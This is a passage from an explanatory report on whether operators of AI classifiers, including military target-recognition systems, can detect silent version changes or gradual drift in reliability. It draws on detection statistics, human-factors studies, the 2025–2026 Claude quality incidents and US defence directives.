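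Running a stored set of pictures through the classifier again can reveal a new version of the classifier but not a change in the weather. Abou Mrad and colleagues similarly warn that a fixed set cannot show whether an AI judge is still reliable on the current mix of cases.

Fresh test pictures can reveal both. An army could photograph its own vehicles at known positions in the current conditions, although these vehicles may be easier or harder to recognise than an opponent's. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest combining the fixed set with expert review of new cases, including a random sample of those the system did not flag. The reviewers should not know what the system decided. The organisation also has to keep developers from tuning the classifier to the test pictures, because a good score would then mean little.

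Test cases might also keep operators alert. Gawron notes that in vigilance experiments, where people watch for rare signals over long periods, participants detected more signals when signals were frequent. An operator who saw a known error every hour might therefore catch more real errors. None of these studies tested this with a classifier, and operators who learned to recognise the test pictures might concentrate only on those.

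### Pooling records

One operator's checks may be too few to reveal anything, while the checks of a whole team are enough. Şenol gives a formula for the smallest drop in accuracy that a simple test can detect. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, it is

smallest drop ≈ (1.64 × *σ*₀ + 0.84 × *σ*₁) / √*n*,

where *n* is the number of checked cases. The terms *σ*₀ and *σ*₁ measure how much single outcomes vary before and after the drop, and each equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)) for an accuracy of *p*. For a fall from 95% to 90%, *n* comes to about 150. An operator who verifies 15 pictures a day would need ten days to collect them, but ten such operators could do it in one.

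The 5% applies to a single test, so a team that repeated the test every day would get a false alarm about once every 20 working days. Correcting for repeated tests increases the smallest drop the test can detect. In Şenol's simulations of conversations that began at 80% accuracy, accuracy had to drop by about 50 percentage points before a monitor with a limited rate of false alarms could reliably detect the change in a single conversation. When the monitor pooled 18 conversations, it could detect drops of 10 points.

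Pooling works best when a change affects all the pooled records, as a new version does. If a lens fogs on one camera out of ten and that camera's reliability falls from 95% to 85%, the pooled figure falls only to 94%, so the team also needs to keep the separate records. Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe a similar fault in product recommendations at the American retailer Target. It affected rarely viewed items in a few categories, so overall figures for clicks or sales could easily have hidden it. They found it because their monitor recorded which items had scored badly.

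### Comparing a short window with a long one

The same monitor checks for abrupt and gradual change separately. Every four hours, a language model scores a sample of recommendations for relevance from 1 to 10. The system calculates the average score and the share of recommendations with very low scores, then makes two comparisons.

- For abrupt change, it compares the latest run with the past 7 days. A rise of 15 percentage points in the share of low scores triggers a warning, as does a drop of 1.5 points in the average score.
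- For gradual change, it compares the past 7 days with the past 30. Here a rise of 10 percentage points or a drop of 1 point is enough.

The longer comparison can reveal a decline too slow to look alarming in any single run. It is simpler than CUSUM, which needs a score for every case, and operators can easily understand its warnings. Nesen and colleagues chose the thresholds by judgement and have not yet measured how long the monitor takes to detect a change or how often it raises a false alarm. The scores also come from a language model that its supplier could replace without notice, so a warning may reflect a change in that model rather than in the recommendations.

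The monitor also misses drift altogether if it is slow enough. If performance declines steadily, the 7-day average describes the system as it was about 3.5 days ago, and the 30-day average as it was about 15 days ago, so the gap between them never exceeds 11.5 days of decline. That gap reaches the 10-point threshold only if the share of low scores rises by almost 0.9 percentage points a day, or about 26 points in a month. At half a point a day, the share would rise by 45 points in three months without a warning from either comparison.

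The software also has a moving standard. The original level still drops out of its longer window, though more slowly than when an operator compares this week with last week. A third comparison, with checked results from the classifier's first month in use, would let a slow decline add up until it crossed the threshold. Those first results have to come from a period when the system was working normally. In Şenol's conversations, accuracy began to fall at the first turn, so there was no normal period to compare with, and the monitors had learned to treat the decline as normal.

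## Do people notice a silent version change, and does an announcement help?

Once a developer updates the classifier, even a careful record of its first month describes a program that no longer runs. The operator therefore needs to know when a new version arrives, but developers do not always announce it. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) tested whether people can notice a version change on their own. Participants did no better than chance, although the two versions differed greatly.

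### Two face recognition programs

The task came from Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website where users try to identify the people in portraits from the American Civil War. A user submits a photograph, and a face recognition program returns a ranked list of similar faces. The user then decides whether any of them shows the same person.

The researchers used two Microsoft programs, released in 2017 and 2021, and first compared them on the portraits in the experiment.

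| | 2017 program | 2021 program |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of faces returned | 378 | 20 |
| Share of correct matches found | 54% | 76% |
| Quality of the ranking (maximum 1) | 0.41 | 0.79 |

Each of 252 people recruited online did eight searches. The computer chose one of the two programs at random for each search. From the second search onwards, participants judged whether the program was the same as in the previous search. To help them, the screen showed how many faces each search had returned, how long it had taken, and how accurate they had rated it.

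Participants were right in 48.87% of 1,764 comparisons.

| | Answered "different" | Answered "same" |
|---|---|---|
| The program had changed | 57% | 43% |
| The program had not changed | 62% | 38% |

People in Mohanty and colleagues' study answered correctly 56.98% of the time when the program had changed and 38.38% of the time when it had not. Mohanty and colleagues write that people were better at identifying changes than at recognising when nothing had changed. But the figures don't show that people could detect changes, because they answered "different" slightly more often when the program had *not* changed. The 57% therefore reflects a general readiness to report change, like that of the people who watched Furuya and colleagues' robot.

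The number of faces was an excellent clue, but it didn't reliably influence people's answers. Neither did response time, even though the researchers made one program take 12 seconds instead of the usual 3 to 5 for some participants. People relied mainly on their own impression of accuracy, and called the programs different when that impression had changed. The paper interprets the statistic behind this finding in opposite ways in two places, so the direction of the effect is less certain than the paper's conclusions suggest.

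Impressions of accuracy depended heavily on the photograph. Each face a participant judged to be a match raised the rating by about 24 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Going from an easy portrait to a hard one could therefore feel like a change of program. One participant, whose program had not changed, decided that it now matched photos "with consideration for ethnic features".

People responded to the better program without recognising it. They rated its accuracy at 34 on average, compared with 18 for the older one, and spent about 17 seconds less on each search. They also identified more of the correct matches on the screen, 63% compared with 56%. Some of this doesn't depend on noticing the change, since a list of 20 faces takes less time to search than a list of 378. When people merely believed that the program had changed, they behaved almost exactly as before.

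The test was hard because participants compared each search only with the one before it, usually for a different photograph. An operator who used one version for months and then another would have much more evidence. Participants didn't improve over their seven comparisons, but seven is very few. The test was also easy in one way, because the researchers asked about a change after every search and displayed the relevant clues. The results show that people can't reliably recognise a version from one output, but people might still notice the change over a hundred outputs. Tan and colleagues' screen inspectors usually reported a ten-point loss of reliability within that many.

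### The same number of errors in different places

Some version changes leave the overall error rate the same, so the operator could not detect them from that rate, however long they watched. Suppose the classifier sorts vehicles into military and civilian, and half of the vehicles have wheels and half have tracks. The old version misclassifies 2% of wheeled vehicles and 18% of tracked ones. The new version misclassifies 18% of wheeled vehicles and 2% of tracked ones, so both versions have an overall error rate of 10%.

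The overall error rate is 10% before and after the change. If the two types arrive in random order, the list of right and wrong labels follows the same probabilities under both versions, so even an ideal observer could not detect the change from that list.

An observer who also records the vehicle type can detect the change quickly. The table gives each outcome's CUSUM score, calculated as before from the two probabilities.

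| Outcome | Probability, old version | Probability, new version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on a wheeled vehicle | 2% | 18% | +2.20 |
| Correct on a wheeled vehicle | 98% | 82% | −0.18 |
| Error on a tracked vehicle | 18% | 2% | −2.20 |
| Correct on a tracked vehicle | 82% | 98% | +0.18 |

After the change, the sum gains an average of 0.249 per wheeled vehicle and 0.131 per tracked vehicle, or 0.190 per case. It reaches the threshold of 6.91 after about 36 cases by the first-order rule, compared with 334 for a fall in reliability from 95% to 90%. In 36 cases, the new version would make about three errors on wheeled vehicles, while the old version would usually have made none.

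This observer knows which change to look for. An observer watching for 20 possible changes, each as easy to detect as this one, could keep a separate sum for each and raise the threshold by ln 20, or about 3. That would preserve the limit on false alarms but lengthen the delay to about 52 cases. So an observer who doesn't know where the errors will move can still do well by recording what kind of picture each error came from.

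### Updates that break an operator's habits

An operator who knows where a classifier tends to fail can focus on those cases. With the old version, it makes sense to accept the label on every wheeled vehicle and check every tracked one by hand. If the checks are perfect, 1% of all pictures end up mislabeled. After a silent change to the new version, the same routine leaves 9% mislabeled, although the classifier is as reliable overall as before.

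*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar problem in medicine. A doctor uses a program that predicts with 95% accuracy whether patients will return to hospital, and over a year she learns that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor may now make worse decisions, even though the program is more accurate overall.

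The researchers tested this with a game in which online workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI assistant called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the right answer computed, but they earned nothing when they did. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting every recommendation also earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

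After 75 of the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers, it still made errors on the same kind of object, but less often. For others, it made errors on only part of the old category, such as *small* blue squares. For a third group, it made errors on objects it had previously got right.

Workers in that third group scored lower than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn its weaknesses again. They would have earned about a cent per object after the update just by accepting every recommendation. Updates that introduced no new errors raised scores. The new errors probably did more damage than they would have in a task with a smaller penalty for accepting a wrong answer. The experiment didn't compare announced updates with silent ones, so it can't show how much a warning would have protected the workers.

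Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves old successes with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right.

A score of 1 means the new version makes no new errors. In the example of wheeled and tracked vehicles, the score can't exceed 0.91, so the new version mislabels at least one in eleven of the pictures that the old one got right.

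Ordinary retraining can produce much lower compatibility scores. The researchers trained pairs of programs to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, using 200 examples for the old version and 5,000 for the new. The new version ranked cases better in every pair, but the compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Developers can raise the score by adding a training penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right. In the researchers' tests, a modest penalty reduced performance only slightly, while achieving a very high compatibility score could reduce it a lot.

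### What a notice settles

If the developer sends a one-line notice that a new version has been running since Tuesday, the operator no longer has to infer that something changed or work out when. The operator should then count errors from before and after the change separately.

A notice should also make an operator more suspicious after seeing the same errors. Ten errors in a hundred pictures are about 7.9 times as likely if reliability is 90% as if it is 95%. An operator with no notice might start with a 1% suspicion that reliability has fallen to 90%, and should raise it to about 7% after seeing these errors. If one new version in four causes such a fall, an operator who knows about the new version should start at 25% and end at about 72%.

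But the notice doesn't reveal whether the new version is better or worse, by how much, or on which pictures. To measure an error rate *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, the operator needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

verified cases. For an error rate of 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, that is 384. An operator who handles 500 pictures a day and learns the right answer for one in ten would need nearly eight days. Measuring an 18% error rate on wheeled vehicles to the same precision would take about 630 verified wheeled vehicles. Telling a 10% error rate from a 5% one is easier than measuring it, and takes about 150 cases by Şenol's formula.

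A developer can save the operator much of this work by including test results.

| Content of the notice | What the operator learns | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the new version | When the program changed | Whether it is better or worse, and where |
| Date and overall error rates of both versions | The direction and rough size of the change | Where the errors have moved |
| Date and error rates for each type of vehicle | Which labels need more checking | Whether the test pictures resemble the operator's |

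With 5,000 test pictures, the developer can measure a 10% error rate to within about 0.8 percentage points. That precision applies only to pictures like those in the test, so an operator working in snow can't rely on a test on summer pictures.

Operators can also overreact to a notice. If they discard everything they knew about the old version, their new estimate will be based on only a few cases. When successive versions usually perform alike, the old record is still a useful starting point.

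Telling people how reliable a system is can affect how closely they watch it, even before they experience any difference. Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, using simulated air traffic control. Participants used automation that detected and resolved conflicts between aircraft but missed one. The researchers used instructions to vary how reliable participants expected the automation to be. People trusted it more when they expected high reliability, and were better at catching the missed conflict when it came while they expected low reliability. A warning that a new version may be worse could make operators more alert in the same way, though catching one failure is different from judging whether failures have become more common.

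### What people make of an update they know about

When people know that a program has changed but not how, they supply their own explanations. Mohanty and colleagues also ran a two-week diary study with ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth. The site had added the 2021 program beside the 2017 one, with a button for switching between them. Users knew which program was new, but nobody told them how the two differed. Each user investigated ten photographs and wrote down which program had been more useful.

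They preferred the new program for 54 photographs, the old one for 27, and both together for 19. One user saw little difference between the programs. Others developed informal explanations of how the programs worked, which the researchers call folk theories, and these often conflicted.

- One user thought the new program concentrated on facial hair, another on the eyes and nose, and a third on hairstyle.
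- Two suspected the old program of matching soldiers by their caps.
- One concluded that the new program could read words written on the photographs.
- Two felt that the old program was slower, although both took the same time to return results. One of them connected this with its longer lists.

A wrong theory about the program can lead to mistakes if it guides checking. A user who believes that the old program matches caps may reject a correct match because both men wear one. The study had only ten users, so it can't show how common such theories are, but it does show that when a program is labelled only "new", experienced users have to guess how it differs from the old one.

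Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, studied announced updates that changed a program's stated reasons but not its advice. In their first experiment, 361 people used a program to help them judge whether mushrooms were poisonous. For each mushroom, the program highlighted the two features that had most influenced its prediction. After 15 mushrooms, the researchers told everyone that the program was being updated, made them wait, and then showed them 15 more.

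All participants received the same predictions throughout. After the update, one group saw the same reasons the old version would have given. For another group, usually about one of the two highlighted features changed, and for the rest, both usually did. The groups with changed reasons reported a change only about a fifth of a standard deviation larger than the group with unchanged reasons did. For the group whose reasons changed most, this difference was not clearly distinguishable from zero. People were only slightly sensitive to what the update had altered, even when they knew exactly when it had happened.

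Changes in the program's reasons did not affect how often people followed its advice. But among the 98 people who had best learned the old version's patterns, those who perceived a larger change in the reasons also tended to think the program had become more accurate. They had no feedback to check this against. They may have treated a visible change as a sign of improvement.

A second experiment involved predicting which borrowers would fail to repay loans, and participants had stronger ideas about what counted as a sensible reason. For some, the update replaced odd reasons, such as the month a loan was issued, with plausible ones, such as the borrower's credit score, and for others it did the reverse. Participants' stated trust and satisfaction rose or fell with how sensible the reasons seemed, although the predictions were the same. An operator could likewise approve of a new version because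 its explanations read better.

The mushroom group whose reasons stayed the same comes close to a test of a notice without a visible change, but every group received a notice, so its effect can't be isolated. A cleaner experiment would tell half the participants about an update that never happened. Mohanty and colleagues propose a related test, in which people use a worse program presented as an improvement, to see whether they favor it because it is new.

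### Showing people the difference

Demonstrations can help people recognise a harmful update. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people trained a computer-controlled character to collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the character's moves, and the computer replaced the character's strategy with the one that best fitted their corrections. The new strategy could be better or worse overall than the old one.

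One group received only a text notice of each update. The others watched the old and new strategies side by side and chose which to keep. This comparison used the board where they had just made corrections, a randomly chosen board, or the board where the two strategies' scores differed most.

Some updates made the character worse across 18 boards. People who saw the board with the largest difference rejected these updates 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the familiar board rejected them only 42.0% of the time, even though the researchers had told them that updates could make performance worse. The researchers attribute this low rejection rate to a tendency to assume that feedback helps. The familiar board may also have misled people, because a strategy that was worse overall could still do well there.

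Operators have some reason to assume an update is an improvement when most updates are. In the group that received only notices, 65% of updates improved the average score across all boards. But an operator who always assumes improvement will accept every harmful update.

The notice-only group ended with worse characters than the group that saw the largest differences, with an average score of 8.11 compared with 9.77. The gap overstates the benefit of the demonstration itself, because the notice-only group could not reject an update. It is fairer to compare the group that saw the largest differences with people who saw randomly chosen boards and could also reject updates, whose characters averaged 9.02.

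A developer could give classifier operators a similar demonstration by running stored pictures through both versions and showing the ones they label differently. In the example of wheeled and tracked vehicles, at least 160 of 1,000 stored pictures would get a different label. If the developer knows the correct labels and sorts those pictures by type of vehicle, the operator could see almost at once that the weakness has moved from tracked vehicles to wheeled ones.

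A bare notice may even raise people's trust in the new version without good reason. Solomon and colleagues cite work by Pareek and colleagues in which simply telling people that a model had been updated helped repair their trust after failures. They also cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which people often kept trusting a system after updates made it worse. After a bad week with the classifier, an operator who hears of a new version may relax before seeing any evidence that it is better.

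### A silent loss at an AI company

Outside the laboratory, people often discover a silent loss of quality through complaints. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classed 53% of 36 publicly documented AI failures as silent, meaning they were found only through audits, complaints or manual review. The sample is small and excludes failures that nobody found.

Starting in August 2025, bugs in the computer systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse. The dates come from Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), and its later account, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

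| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | A bug begins to affect a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Early August | Some users report worse answers |
| 26 August | A separate bug begins to affect some requests to three models |
| 29 August | The earlier bug starts to have more impact |
| Late August | Anthropic investigates as complaints become more frequent and persistent |
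| 4–5 September | Both bugs stop affecting answers |
| 9 September | Anthropic publicly confirms the two bugs |
| 12 September | Anthropic reports that it has identified the root causes of the quality problems |
| 17 September | Anthropic publishes its full account, which describes three bugs |

Public confirmation came 35 days after the onset, although some users had complained within days. Those early complaints don't prove that individual users detected the change so quickly, because few requests were affected at first and a service with millions of users receives complaints about quality even when nothing has changed. Anthropic found the early reports hard to distinguish from the usual complaints. Even in the worst hour, on 31 August, the bugs affected only 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*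 (2025).

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, went through both announced and silent changes in spring 2026. The company describes three of these changes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how long the assistant thought by default and explained the change in a message inside the product. Users soon complained that the assistant seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added reminders that they could change the setting, but most kept the lower default, and the company reversed the decision on 7 April.

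On 26 March, a bug began deleting the assistant's record of its own reasoning at every turn in some sessions, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated checks, and Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. Finally, on 16 April, the company added an instruction to keep replies short. Weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

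The changes were each abrupt, but they affected different users at different times. Together they looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation", so people who studied all the complaints at once could easily have missed the individual changes. The March announcement gave users a likely explanation for what they were experiencing, but it may also have prompted some of them to find fault.

Anthropic says it could identify and fix the problems because users sent specific, reproducible examples. An operator of the vehicle classifier could likewise save each wrongly labelled picture with its label and the date, so that the developer can run the classifier on it again and compare the labels.

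## What could the operator of a military recognition system notice?

A soldier who uses a recognition system can also save wrongly labelled pictures, but the armed force's rules determine whether that soldier hears about a new version. The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive on weapons that select targets by themselves or help people select them. It applies to a classifier that points out possible targets to the operator of an armed drone. It does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that aren't weapons, so the same classifier could fall outside the directive when analysts use it to sort pictures from an unarmed drone.

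### Who must test a new version, and who must hear about it

After a weapon's first operational tests, the armed service that owns it must test any further change to make sure critical safety features still work as well as before. These tests may also measure accuracy, but the directive does not explicitly require the error rate to stay the same. A new version that is right 90% of the time instead of 95% could pass if its safety features were intact.

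The service must also monitor the weapon for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing. The stated purpose is to ensure that the weapon still avoids unintended attacks and resists outside interference. This duty is least clear for missed targets, because a classifier that misses more tanks does not cause unintended attacks by doing so. Missed targets are also the errors that operators find hardest to see.

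Weapons that can attack without further human input face stricter rules, with exceptions for some defensive and non-lethal systems. Before such a weapon enters service, senior officials must confirm that someone is monitoring changes in its surroundings, data and use that could contribute to failures. That would include snow or a fogged lens. A new version needs another senior review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. A classifier that only suggests targets to a person doesn't need this review.

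What operators learn depends on the rules for training and displays. The services must review training periodically so that operators understand what a system can and cannot do in realistic conditions. The display must give "transparent feedback on system status". No passage explicitly requires anyone to tell operators about a new version or a change in the error rate. A service could read "system status" to include the version number, or to mean only that the system is switched on and working.

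American policy in 2026 has favoured speed. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a campaign group's critical account, describes a January memo in which the department prioritised adopting AI faster. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". It also gave the department 90 days to update the directive, so the duties described here may change. In a letter published by his office, Senator Ruben Gallego warned against a revision that shortens testing. New guidance on AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September, according to Harper's *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026). If programmers work faster, operators may have to get used to new versions more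 often.

The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That should stop a supplier from silently replacing a model. But a procurement official could approve the new version without anyone telling the crew that uses it.

Britain's standard is "appropriate human oversight", which The Cove, an Australian Army website, attributes to Joint Service Publication 936 of November 2024. The phrase is too broad to establish whether oversight includes telling operators about an update.

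### Two groups of drone operators

If nobody tells operators about a change, a supervisor might hope to detect it from how much the operators trust the system. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) tested whether trust reflects reliability among 22 US Army drone operators, who averaged about six years' experience and 878 flight hours.

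Each operator flew a one-hour mission in the Army's simulator, usually after a duty day of more than twelve hours. The main job was to search for an important target in a busy civilian area. The operators also tried out a new aid that reported the positions of enemy armoured personnel carriers, and they had to check each report and confirm or deny it. The aid was 90% accurate for half the operators and 70% accurate for the other half, and all its errors were false positives.

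Afterwards, the two groups gave similar answers on two standard trust questionnaires, although one group's aid had made false positives three times as often as the other's. The operators may still have noticed a difference, because on single questions those with the better aid rated it as more consistent and were readier to believe it over themselves when unsure. The researchers also found a difference in trust once they accounted for tiredness, and it was largest among the most tired operators. That finding is fragile because the analysis divided 22 people into six groups.

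The experiment was also small. The researchers planned to test 34 operators, but pandemic restrictions limited them to 22. With 22 operators, they had only about a 60% chance of detecting even the large difference in trust they expected.

The main limitation for studying whether operators notice change is that each aid's reliability stayed the same. Each operator used one aid for an hour and had nothing to compare it with. The results suggest that a supervisor could receive similar trust ratings for a good aid and a mediocre one, but they can't show whether an operator would notice a good aid becoming mediocre.

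### One serious mistake

People can also lose trust in a system that has not become less reliable. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people recruited online to act as either military operators or social media moderators. Each person saw a classifier label 14 pictures. It made either no errors or one false positive, which came first, last or at a random point. Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the classifier from 1 to 5. Another 117 people had judged beforehand which errors were serious.

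In the military task, a serious error on the last picture left trust about 0.85 points lower than no error, and about 0.91 points lower than a minor error in the same position. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

One error in 14 pictures is almost no evidence of a decline, because a classifier that stays 95% reliable makes at least one error in that many pictures about half the time. A serious error is better evidence than a minor one only if serious errors used to be rarer. The participants had little reason to think the classifier had changed, though they were right to worry about the consequences of the error.

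The social media moderators showed no significant drop in trust after a serious final error. However, the overall analysis found no significant difference between the two tasks, so the military setting may not have mattered. When Freel and colleagues left out the people who had seen no errors, the effects of severity and timing were only just significant. The participants were not soldiers, and they rated their trust only once. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence that trust ratings are a poor guide to the error rate.

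### How long would a crew need?

Applying the formula for detection delay to a plausible posting is a better way to estimate how soon anyone could notice a change. The figures below are hypothetical.

- The vehicle classifier starts at 95% reliability.
- Each operator works one shift a day and handles 400 pictures per shift.
- Someone later verifies one picture in 100, chosen at random, so each operator learns the right answer for four pictures a day.
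- Five operators make up a crew, and ten crews use the same classifier.
- Each crew serves for 90 days before another replaces it.

The slow drift takes 180 days, roughly the time from summer to winter. The table gives the delay for an ideal observer who uses the same cautious threshold as before and knows both the classifier's normal error rate and the size of the change to look for.

| Change in reliability | One operator's cases | One crew's cases | All ten crews' cases |
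|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden fall from 95% to 75% | 8 days | 2 days | Same day |
| Sudden fall from 95% to 90% | 84 days | 17 days | 2 days |
| Drift from 95% to 90% over 180 days | 200 days | 113 days | 51 days |

The sudden 20-point loss takes about 31 verified cases to detect. One operator's verified errors would rise from about one every five days to one a day, which an attentive person would probably notice within a week or two. A drop to 30%, as reported for Project Maven, would take about five verified cases to detect, or little more than a day.

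The sudden five-point loss is much harder to notice. One operator's verified errors would rise from about one every five days to two. An operator would need 84 days to be sure of the change, so it would have to come in the first week of the posting for them to be sure before they left. In those 84 days, the classifier would make about 1,670 extra errors on that operator's pictures and about 83,000 across all fifty operators. If the ten crews pooled their results and acted on them immediately, the extra errors across all operators would total about 1,670.

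The cautious threshold puts a lone operator at a disadvantage. In the test for a fall to 90%, it would produce roughly one false alarm a year from the pooled cases and about one every fifty years from a single operator's cases. An operator who accepted a false alarm every 250 days could use the looser test described earlier, which needs 101 verified cases. That operator would detect the fall to 90% in about 25 days, and a similarly loose test would detect the fall to 75% in about five. A test on the pooled cases would still detect the fall to 90% more than ten times as quickly.

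A change of operator makes the drift harder to notice. The first operator serves while reliability falls from 95% to 92.5%, and the second while it falls from 92.5% to 90%. Over 90 days, the first operator would see about 22 or 23 errors among 360 verified pictures, compared with 18 if reliability had stayed at 95%. Chance often produces a difference that large. The second operator starts with a classifier that is already worse and may take its error rate as normal.

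An operator needs about 200 verified cases just to measure a normal error rate of 5% to within three percentage points. At four cases a day, that takes 50 days, more than half the posting. A whole crew would need about ten days, and all ten crews together would need about one.

All these delays depend on the share of pictures that someone verifies. If it were one in ten, the sudden losses would take a tenth as long to detect. If it were one in 1,000, a lone operator using the cautious threshold would need more than two years to detect the five-point loss. A crew may detect a local decline, such as one caused by snow in a single valley, sooner from its own cases than from the pooled record.

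A person who relied on memory would probably do worse than an ideal observer with the same tolerance for false alarms. If the operator remembered only four or five cases, like Norton's participants, that would cover about one day's verified pictures. Tan's screen inspectors saw 100 cases in one sitting, but this operator would take 25 days to see as many.

### Do trained operators know their equipment better?

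Soldiers who have used one system for months might object that they know it far better than students know a task after an hour of pressing buttons. They can also look at a picture themselves instead of waiting for someone else to verify it.

The earlier calculation of disagreements partly supports this reply. An ideal observer can detect a fall from 95% to 90% without any verified cases by tracking how often the operator and the classifier disagree. How long detection takes depends on the operator's skill and on how many pictures the operator judges before seeing the classifier's label.

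| Operator's own accuracy | Judges all 400 pictures a day | Judges 40 pictures a day |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2 days | 17 days |
| 80% | 7 days | 70 days |

Expertise therefore matters a great deal. An operator who is right 95% of the time could detect the change in 17 days by judging one picture in ten, whereas someone who waited for verified results would need 84 days. But the method fails if snow or camouflage misleads both the operator and the classifier, and judging every picture would eliminate most of the labour savings.

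Knowledge of error types can help even more. Suppose an experienced operator knows that the classifier calls a fuel truck a tank in only one verified case in 1,000. After a change, this mistake accounts for all the extra errors, so it now occurs in 51 cases in 1,000. An ideal observer who counted only this mistake would need about 46 verified cases to detect the change, or 11 days at four cases a day. A newcomer who counted all errors alike would need 84 days. An operator usually can't know in advance which mistake will become common, but could watch for 20 equally rare ones, which would require a higher threshold and take about 16 days.

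Knowing the types of error adds little if the new errors resemble the old ones. If every type doubles, for example, the operator has to rely on the error count to notice the change.

An experienced operator may also know that the first snow fell on Monday, that someone knocked the camera during maintenance, or that the opposing army has received a new model of truck. Any of these is a reason to suspect that errors will increase, and to check more pictures. Such knowledge can also explain a drop in detections. If the classifier reports fewer tanks, an operator has less reason to blame it if they know that an armoured brigade has just withdrawn than if they know the brigade is still there.

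The evidence on how well trained people judge a system's reliability is less encouraging. Wilson and colleagues mention Army operators of the Shadow drone who land it by hand instead of using its highly reliable automatic landing, although landing by hand involves a complex checklist and a greater risk of human error. They may have reasons other than distrust, such as keeping up their skills, but long familiarity evidently doesn't ensure that people rely on a system as much as its record justifies.

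The same report cites an analysis of incidents in which Patriot air-defence missiles hit friendly forces. The analysis concluded that complex technology increases the need for expertise. This is a good reason to train operators, but it doesn't show that trained operators can detect a small change in an error rate.

The operators in the simulator had about six years of experience with drones and one hour with the aid. An update to the aid puts every operator in a similar position. Their knowledge of the terrain and the enemy is still useful, but what they learned about the old version's weak points may mislead them.

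Experience also can't reveal tanks that nobody finds, or the error rate from before the operator arrived. The operator depends on the previous crew for that earlier rate. If the crew hands over a record of 18 errors in 360 verified pictures, with the version number and dates, the operator starts with a baseline that would otherwise take months to collect. The operator has no figure to compare with the errors of the next 90 days if the crew says only that the classifier is "pretty good".
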